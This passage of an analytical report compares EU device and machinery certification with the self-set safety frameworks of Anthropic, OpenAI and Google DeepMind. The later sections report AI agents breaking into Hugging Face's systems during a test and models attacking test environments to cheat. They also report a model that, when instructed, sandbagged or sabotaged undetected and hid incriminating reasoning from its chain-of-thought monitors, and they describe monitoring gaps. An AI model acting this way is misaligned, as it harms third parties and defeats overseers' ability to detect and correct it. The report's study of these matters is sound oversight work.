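Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from such checks, though the warning may still be right. According to a mid-2026 report from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, Parliament aimed to vote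 in early 2027. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, so the current Rule 11 still applies.

### Where device law and the AI Act overlap

The maker of the stroke tool will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the notified body checks these requirements as part of the device procedure, so the maker does not need a separate assessment. The maker can also run one quality system for both laws.

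The amendment also lets the Commission limit a specific duty under the AI Act that duplicates device law, if device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well on that point and overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and duties this covers, and on what conditions.

For the stroke tool, risk management is a likely candidate for equivalence, because device law already requires it in detail. The AI Act's rules on training data are probably a harder case. A notified body examining a device file will look for evidence that the tool works, but the AI Act also specifically requires the training data to represent the people the tool will be used on. If the Commission treated the two as equivalent, a tool trained mostly on scans of men might get less scrutiny for that fault. Much therefore depends on whether the Commission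 compares the laws duty by duty, as the amendment requires, or relies on a general impression that medical devices are already well regulated.

Medical Device Network reports that the proposed device revision would take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk scope altogether, much as the July amendment did with machinery. The Commission may therefore have to write detailed limits by August 2027 for duties that the revision later removes.

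Moving software into Class I would have a similar effect even if devices stayed within the AI Act's scope. A reclassified program would no longer need a notified body's review and, unless Annex III listed its use, would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act.

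## Machinery: self-assessment, outside testing and safety functions that learn

EU machinery law lets most manufacturers assess their own products. The law that applies until 20 January 2027 is the Machinery Directive, Directive 2006/42/EC. A chainsaw can go on sale without a notified body's certificate, whereas a program that helps a doctor choose a treatment normally needs one.

Annex IV of the directive lists 23 categories of more dangerous products, including chainsaws and the car lifts used in garages. Makers may assess even these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the essential requirements. If no such standards exist, or a maker prefers its own solution, the maker must go to a notified body, which either examines the type of machine or approves the maker's full quality assurance system.

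A dangerous machine gets an outside check only when its maker has no suitable standard or chooses not to use one. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) surveyed firms on how often they had used each route in the previous five years. On average, about 80% of assessments were self-assessments of products outside Annex IV and 10% were self-assessments of Annex IV products. Type examinations made up 8%, and approvals of a full quality assurance system 2%. These are rough figures from firms that chose to answer, but they suggest that makers assessed about half of Annex IV products themselves.

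### Two lists instead of one

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. It lists the more dangerous products in Parts A and B of its Annex I.

| Product | Examples | Procedures open to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools, safety components that learn | Modules B and C together, module H, or module G |
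| Part B | Chainsaws, hand-loaded metal presses, devices that detect people | Module A if the maker follows standards that cover everything, otherwise the same as Part A |
| Not listed | Lawnmowers, 3D printers | Module A |

Every procedure open to a Part A maker involves a notified body, which examines the type, audits the quality system or tests each unit. Following a standard does not remove this requirement. The maker cannot sell the product until it has completed the procedure, and the notified body's number must appear next to the CE marking. A factory buying a Part A product can therefore see that an outside body took part, even if that body examined only the design.

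Two of the six entries in Part A concern AI. One covers safety components sold separately that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with such systems built in, but requires outside assessment only for the learning system. A press maker that followed the standards could assess the rest of the press itself.

The two lists do not simply separate very dangerous products from fairly dangerous ones. A category belongs on one of them if it presents a "serious inherent potential risk", which the Commission judges from the probability and severity of harm. It goes into Part A if at least one further condition holds:

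- Standards or common specifications for the relevant requirements are missing.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the maker has taken precautions.
- Makers keep misapplying the standards, and market surveillance has not put this right.
- Existing methods of assessing risk are uncertain for a new technology.

Each condition is a reason to doubt that a maker following a standard will produce a safe machine. Such doubt seems a better basis for requiring outside assessment than severity alone, because a notified body helps most where the maker's own check is least reliable. Safety components that learn would probably meet at least the last condition, and perhaps the one about missing standards. The Commission can move categories between the two parts, so it could move learning components to Part B once good standards exist.

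### Three cameras for one press

To see how the lists work, suppose the press program from earlier sections watches through a camera and its maker sells the system separately as a safety component.

The simplest version uses a fixed rule. It compares each picture with one of the empty press and stops the machine if more than a set number of pixels have changed. An engineer chose that number, and it stays the same. Because the device detects people, it belongs in Part B. The maker can use module A if it follows harmonised standards for such devices that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, the maker needs a notified body.

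The maker trains a neural network on pictures of hands, sleeves and tools, then freezes it before sale, so every customer gets the same program and it never changes. It is unclear whether this model is "self-evolving", because the regulation does not define the term.

On the narrow reading, a frozen model has stopped evolving and belongs in Part B with the fixed rule. Other parts of the regulation support this reading. It requires makers to consider hazards that may arise from a machine's "intended evolution" after sale, which makes little sense for a program that cannot change. The recitals also describe machinery that can "learn to perform new actions".

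Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, interprets the rule broadly. It argues that a model evolves during training and the results show up in use, so most components based on machine learning would need the stricter procedure. This interpretation fits the rule's purpose better than it fits the wording. Nobody can read off how a neural network recognises a hand, whether or not the network is still learning, and the usual ways of assessing risk may be equally uncertain in both cases.

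The choice of reading may matter less at first than it seems, because even in Part B the maker can do its own assessment of the frozen model only if standards for detection devices cover all the relevant requirements. Standards written for simpler sensors may not cover a trained model. But once suitable standards exist, the narrow reading would let the maker sell, without any outside check, a neural network that guards people's hands. In the meantime, a cautious maker can use modules B and C, which are valid on either reading.

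In this version, the camera's model keeps learning in the factory. Suppose workers press a button whenever the machine stops for no reason, and the model learns from each press. It might usefully learn to ignore a new lamp, but it might also learn to ignore dark sleeves because workers wearing them press the button most. This version clearly belongs in Part A, so the maker must go to a notified body.

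Testing alone cannot provide the evidence here, because the count of clean trials normally restarts whenever the program changes. If a model updates itself every night, 3,000 successful stops in June are weak evidence of how it will perform in September. The regulation therefore limits what the model may learn. The maker must set the limits of the safety function in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to danger, even during a learning phase. The maker must also make it possible to correct the machine at any time, and to record data on the system's safety decisions and keep them for a year.

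The notified body's most useful work is therefore to check that those limits hold. It could press the "false stop" button hundreds of times and see whether the camera still recognises a dark sleeve. But the maker chooses the assessment module. Under modules B and C, the notified body does not audit how the maker monitors the camera after sale, and under module H it may never try the button. The regulation requires only one of these checks, although a safety component that learns needs both the test and the audit.

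A factory that changes a machine may have to assess it again. Under the regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" if the maker did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make certain extra protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes the change then takes on the maker's duties. If the maker planned for the machine to keep learning, that learning is not a substantial modification. A factory that badly retrained a camera whose model had been frozen could argue that its change did not call for a new guard. The definition fits mechanical changes better than software that has become slightly less accurate.

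### AI requirements move into machinery law

The legislators who wrote the machinery regulation expected the AI Act to apply to AI in machinery as well. But the July 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products in Section B, the AI Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but nearly all its requirements apply to makers only through the law for that product.

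The European Union's amendment requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, as well as the duties to run a quality system, keep logs, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. The new requirements must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for AI in toys or medical devices.

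The move does not change the two lists, so a learning camera will need outside assessment from 20 January 2027. For about 18 months, notified bodies will have to assess it using the machinery regulation's own rules on learning, without the more detailed rules on matters such as training data.

The legislators justified the move by saying that the two laws might overlap and that makers needed simpler rules. Their argument has some force, because a camera maker would otherwise have had to meet two sets of requirements on risk, documentation and control systems, and machinery assessors already understand the injuries that machines such as presses can cause. Industry representatives had taken a similar position in the 2018 evaluation, when they asked the Commission to clarify the rules on AI through standards and other non-legislative means. Some member states wanted the safety requirements to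 address AI more explicitly, and one suggestion was to include Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

The change was disputed. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, it came at short notice and "long remained contentious". There are at least three grounds for concern in the amendment itself:

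- The protection depends on a text that does not exist yet. The Commission will write it, and Parliament and the Council can block it within two months, or four if they extend the period, but cannot amend it.
- The AI Act's new codes, which limit notified bodies to the kinds of AI they are competent to assess, no longer include machinery. An assessor of the press camera will not need the code for image processing, so national authorities will have to check that skill under machinery law.
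- The AI Act's fines no longer apply to these systems. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of machinery law, and they may be lower.

None of these makes weaker protection inevitable. If the Commission's text closely copied the AI Act's requirements, much the same duties would apply to the press camera, and a notified body would still have to assess a learning system before it reached the market.

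Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may rely on the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the new AI requirements. But self-assessment under Part B requires standards specific to the category of machine, and a general standard on AI robustness is not specific to devices that detect people. The amendment does not settle whether a maker using a frozen model could combine the two kinds of standard and skip the notified body.

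### No usable accident data

In its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission could not judge these rules by comparing injuries from machines that makers assessed themselves with injuries from machines that notified bodies examined. Accident records covered the type of injury, the industry and the worker's job, but not the type of machine or whether the machine or the person was at fault. No public source was detailed enough for a robust analysis by type of machine. The evaluation therefore provides no accident rate for Annex IV machines and no evidence that either form of assessment prevents more injuries.

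The Commission reported that fatal accidents in manufacturing, construction and agriculture combined fell by 29% between 2008 and 2013, and other accidents by 28%, after adjustment for changes in employment. It accepted that it could not establish a clear link between this fall and the directive. Yet it valued the fall at €401 million a year, compared that with the directive's annual cost of about €136 million, and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the costs. The comparison does not show this, because it credits the directive with the whole improvement, even though the Commission acknowledged in a footnote that work culture and better health care could have contributed.

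The evaluation also surveyed people on which procedures protect users best. Of those who gave an opinion, 49% called type examination by a notified body very effective, 41% said the same of self-assessment of Annex IV products under harmonised standards, and only 29% said so of approval of a full quality assurance system. The respondents were volunteers giving their impressions, so the small gap between type examination and self-assessment means little.

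Authorities from 13 member states jointly inspected chainsaws and vehicle servicing lifts, both listed in Annex IV. They found significantly more technical faults in products that had gone through type examination than in self-assessed ones, and every product without a technical fault was self-assessed. The Commission concluded that outside assessment was no more effective than the maker's own checks.

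The evaluation does not support so strong a conclusion. It does not give the number of products in each group, and the groups probably differed from the start. A maker could assess itself only if it followed the standards in full, so makers with unusual designs or gaps in their compliance had to go to a notified body. If the inspectors used the same standards to look for faults, self-assessed products would also have had an advantage. Nor does a technical fault necessarily lead to an injury. The result does show that a notified body's certificate does not guarantee that a product is free of faults, so the competence of these bodies matters. Some firms had complained that these bodies interpreted the requirements inconsistently and were losing their knowledge of particular machines.

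In 2023 the legislators nevertheless put vehicle servicing lifts in Part A, where outside assessment is compulsory, and left chainsaws in Part B. This would be justified if makers were misapplying the standards, but the inspection result does not justify it, because the lifts and saws with no technical faults had all been self-assessed.

Self-assessment also relies on authorities to catch mistakes after products are sold. About three quarters of the businesses consulted for the evaluation had not had a machinery inspection in the previous five years, and around half reported that no authority had ever inspected any of their products. Many makers hired notified bodies even where the law no longer required it, to protect their reputation and reassure customers. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the new regulation, cites the law's gaps on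 AI and robotics as a reason for revising it.

The regulation may eventually produce better data. Member states had to send the European Commission information on accidents, near misses and defects for each listed category by 20 July 2025, and must do so again every five years. The Commission's guidance lists the codes under which these machines might appear in European accident statistics. These data could show how many people are hurt by presses. To find out whether outside testing prevents injuries, investigators would also have to record which assessment procedure each press had gone through.

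## AI developers' own safety frameworks: what a higher level triggers

The leading AI developers check their models against levels that they wrote themselves, whereas a press maker that assesses its own machine still has to meet requirements that legislators wrote. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

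Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are model abilities that trigger stronger safeguards or review. A model's level therefore depends on what it can do, unlike a system's tier under the AI Act, which depends on its purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted commitments of this kind in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, argued that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what a developer should do if it does.

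### Who decides, and what must follow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, and applies them separately to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For example, a model that can break into well-defended systems is a danger to others while it is still being tested.

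OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before the company releases the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, staff must also write a safety case before large-scale use inside the company.

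| | Anthropic, since February 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, on the advice of an internal group | Internal councils |
| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a much more capable model | Tests and expert assessments | Early warning tests, then a safety case |
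| Does release wait for the result? | Yes, for internal approval | Yes, for safeguards that management judges sufficient | Yes, for internal approval |
| What follows if safeguards fall short | Disclosure, with a promise of delay in only two situations | No release at High, and no unprotected development at Critical | No release |

Anthropic's framework is the oldest of the three and has changed the most.

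### Anthropic's third level, applied without a confirmed threshold

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became capable enough, Anthropic had to put the next level's safeguards in place. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the same promise, not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

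The third level of Anthropic's safety framework covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had passed that threshold. It took on the burden of proof by applying the third level's safeguards anyway when it released the model.

The main change for users was a set of classifiers, smaller AI programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous content about such weapons. Anthropic exempted some trusted users, paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and tightened security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

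The company could not settle the question first. In a post explaining its later change of policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

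A company that treats doubt as a reason for more protection is using its framework well. But Anthropic also moved in the opposite direction that month. Eight days before applying the third level, it amended a footnote in that level's security standard. The standard had excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state.

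Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a trick for defeating the classifiers was more likely to give them that access than theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable for weapons, but Anthropic adjusted the standard just before it had to meet it, and no outsider had to agree that the argument was sound.

### From fixed levels to Risk Reports

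On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It kept the third level's safeguards for existing models but stopped tying future abilities to fixed lists of safeguards. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July and names four thresholds:

- Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, for people with basic technical training.
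- The ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- Enough independence, and enough access to sensitive systems, for a model to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
- The ability to automate or dramatically speed up research, above all research on AI.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan alongside what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two can differ a great deal. At the second threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a well-funded team could not reliably misuse the model or steal it. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

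The fourth threshold shows how hard it is to turn a worry into a test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI makes two years' progress in one and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. If computing power and better methods each normally triple effective training in a year, the normal yearly gain is a factor of 9, and doubling the pace would make it 9 × 9, or 81.

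The comparison must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to a factor of 3 a year, but AI researchers kept it at 9. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since a factor of 9 is two successive factors of 3, but the threshold would not be crossed because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, arguing that progress in such a case may just continue at its old pace. If chips became plentiful again, though, progress could accelerate quickly without the threshold having been crossed beforehand.

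Anthropic had already found the previous version of this threshold hard to apply. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic now writes up its judgement in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model in public use. It also covers unreleased models that Anthropic uses itself, if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. It must describe the threats, the test results and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose where its practice differed from what the previous report described.

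Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then approve it and decide what it means for Anthropic's plans. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

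The evidence is an argument built from many tests and observations, with no pass mark. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case that a model will not carry out catastrophic sabotage rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with those of the developer, is very unlikely. The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also contains Claude's review of this assessment.

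The duty to report departures has already led to an embarrassing disclosure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the August report revealed that the bioweapon classifiers had been off for about 11 months in exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. Classifiers were the central safeguard of the third level, so the company had not fully applied the level it claimed for much of the time since May 2025. If the rule had required Anthropic only to state its level, outsiders might never have learned this.

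The August report also raised one risk rating, for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The policy attaches no particular safeguard to this change, whereas crossing a threshold under the old system was supposed to trigger a defined set of measures.

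Anthropic now sets out its plans for improving its safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains public goals instead of binding commitments. One goal from February 2026 was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round the classifiers that would match or beat everyone in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Non-binding goals can evidently lead to work being done, although Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

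### When an outsider must read the report

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model covered by the report has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. If a model has crossed only a weapons threshold, a review is not compulsory, however much Anthropic redacts. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

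The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strict. The reviewer sees a nearly complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend on it and similar companies for its survival. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality, and Anthropic asks them to do so within 30 days. But they cannot hold up a release, and Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after it goes to the board, when the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board considers the report, and may make this a requirement.

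A weakness in the first condition soon became visible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the August report's section on automated research, with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

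Crossing that threshold makes outside review compulsory, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. A company that wrongly concludes that its models are below the threshold would also conclude that outside review is not required. In this case, Anthropic let METR do a review anyway, which is how the disagreement became known.

A report two weeks later said that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, adds that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. In early December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy, so the activation did not come with new rules.

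### The argument over the dropped pause

Anthropic's rewritten framework drops the general promise to stop and commits the company to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and must then match them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing at other times, but does not promise to.

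Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful company stops while others go on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

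Anthropic also gives a practical reason. The old policy left its fourth and fifth levels largely undefined, and the security they would probably have needed may be more than any single company can achieve. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a level of protection that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and considers it currently impossible without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have set requirements for the higher levels that were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the levels' purpose.

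A promise to stop gives a company a strong reason to conclude that its model is just below the threshold, and unclear tests make that easy. A company may be more willing to admit danger if it loses less by doing so, and the August report is some evidence of this.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, or argued against regulation, because the company had said it would stop. The complaint also applies to any new commitment, since readers now know that the company may withdraw a promise as the time to make sacrifices for it approaches. Anthropic replaced the pledge before reaching the higher levels and presents this as honesty. A critic could answer that a promise to stop matters only when the company nears those levels.

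The remaining commitments are unlikely to stop anything soon. One condition requires clear evidence that Anthropic is alone in the lead, which it cannot have while several companies have models of similar ability. The other requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every rival, including those that publish little. Each company can wait for the others to slow down first, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

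### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI soon faced the kind of decision that Anthropic had said a company could not realistically make alone. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model still in development. Its earlier models had reached High at most. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

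Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and automatically monitored everything the model did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broad slowdown and gave both the incident and the finding about Astra as reasons. The table separates the two reasons as far as OpenAI's own accounts allow.

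| Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Immediate halt to research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The incident |
| Stronger isolation of research computers from the internet and one another | The incident, with the strictest controls for Astra and cyber models |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Mainly the incident |
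| Largest planned training run put on hold | Both |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the new controls | The Critical finding |
| Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, beyond training and tests | The Critical finding |
| Encryption and tighter access for saved copies of Astra | The Critical finding |

The cause of OpenAI's two-week training pause is the least certain entry. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training systems. The pause also covered models other than Astra, which fits a response to the incident better than a response to a finding about one model.

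OpenAI says the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, its teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to stop the work, so an agent could continue for up to an hour after the problem is first detected. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as it stood in July, had gaps.

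The incident shows that OpenAI had set the threshold for safeguards during development too high. Its framework required them only at Critical, and Astra was the first model to reach that level. The models that broke into Hugging Face were therefore below it, and they did so during an internal test. The framework did not require safeguards against this because it treated models at High as dangerous mainly after release. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High.

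Fortune describes OpenAI's framework as committing the company to pause development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of the new controls, and continued some training and testing under them. It restarted the largest run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. On a strict reading of that commitment, this was a partial pause that ended before the company had formally settled Astra's risk level. In OpenAI's favour, the purpose of the pause was to get safeguards in place, and the company did delay work that it could have rushed.

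### Released at Critical

OpenAI based the level on test results and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In the expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

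OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming the level and less than four weeks after first raising the alarm. The framework allows a Critical model to go on sale if OpenAI believes that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. In November it introduced a separate model for security work, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

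The safeguards for ordinary users start with the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made five such attempts, and each was independent, at least one would succeed 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. Refusals alone would therefore not be enough at this level. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so these figures don't measure how well the whole system works.

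OpenAI also worried that the model might attack others on its own. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation during which the Hugging Face break-in happened, and added tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the rule of three, no attempts in 100 tests would rule out only rates above about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical account that accompanies the model, to explain how this test related to Astra's training. It added that seeing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable, partly because models may recognise tests.

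The most troubling finding concerns OpenAI's monitors, which read Astra's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being noticed, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI notes that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. The company still raised the level and released the model, even though this monitoring, one of its main safeguards, had become less effective.

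In its August posts, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to suit more capable models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practices, from isolated test environments to incident handling. No revised framework seems to have appeared by early December, so the rules OpenAI wrote without anticipating the Hugging Face incident are still formally in place. OpenAI's current practices are stricter, but it could relax them without amending the framework.

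### The risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers who follow the Code must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any their model has reached, so that they decide in advance what would count as a higher level of risk. They must also explain which tiers they consider acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

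The Code leaves the developer to set the risk thresholds, as the companies' own frameworks do. However, the developer has to submit its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask questions and can impose fines if the company breaks the Act.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) responded by announcing a second framework, which explains how its practices match the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework. According to this new *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one depends on the legal thresholds for how much computing power went into a model. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document. A model could therefore be in one tier for the regulator and another for the company, so a reader would have to check both documents to know what had to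 happen next.

### Companies that set, apply and rewrite their own levels

The obvious objection to these frameworks is that each company grades itself against a scale it can change. Anthropic's record partly supports this objection. The company published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Its changes to the insider footnote and the pause pledge also reduced its obligations.

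Anthropic has also tightened its policy. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. It publishes every version, usually with the changes marked, so critics can see what changed. The levels also needed to be open to revision, because the company wrote the first ones when its models were essentially chat programs. The objection to companies changing their own rules is strongest when a company changes a rule shortly before it would apply, and Anthropic's policy lets its board approve such a change after only consulting the trust.

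Companies do sometimes act on their own levels. Anthropic put costly safeguards on a model that might not have needed them, and OpenAI delayed a flagship product although nobody outside the company could have stopped its release. Fortune notes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. A sceptic can reply that these decisions involved delays of weeks, or protections the company could afford. Neither case shows what a company would do if caution meant falling a year behind, which is the situation in which Anthropic withdrew its promise.

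Outsiders are gaining access to developers' safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the right to publish. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good.

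None of these assessors can refuse a certificate, as a notified body can for a press whose safety system fails to detect a gloved hand. The bills before Congress would give the US government that kind of power. Without a new law, a developer could make a smaller change by letting an outside reviewer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, while still choosing the safeguards itself. If METR had held that role when it disagreed with Anthropic about the July models, its judgment would have determined which rules applied to them.

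## Recall rates of medical devices under lighter and stricter review

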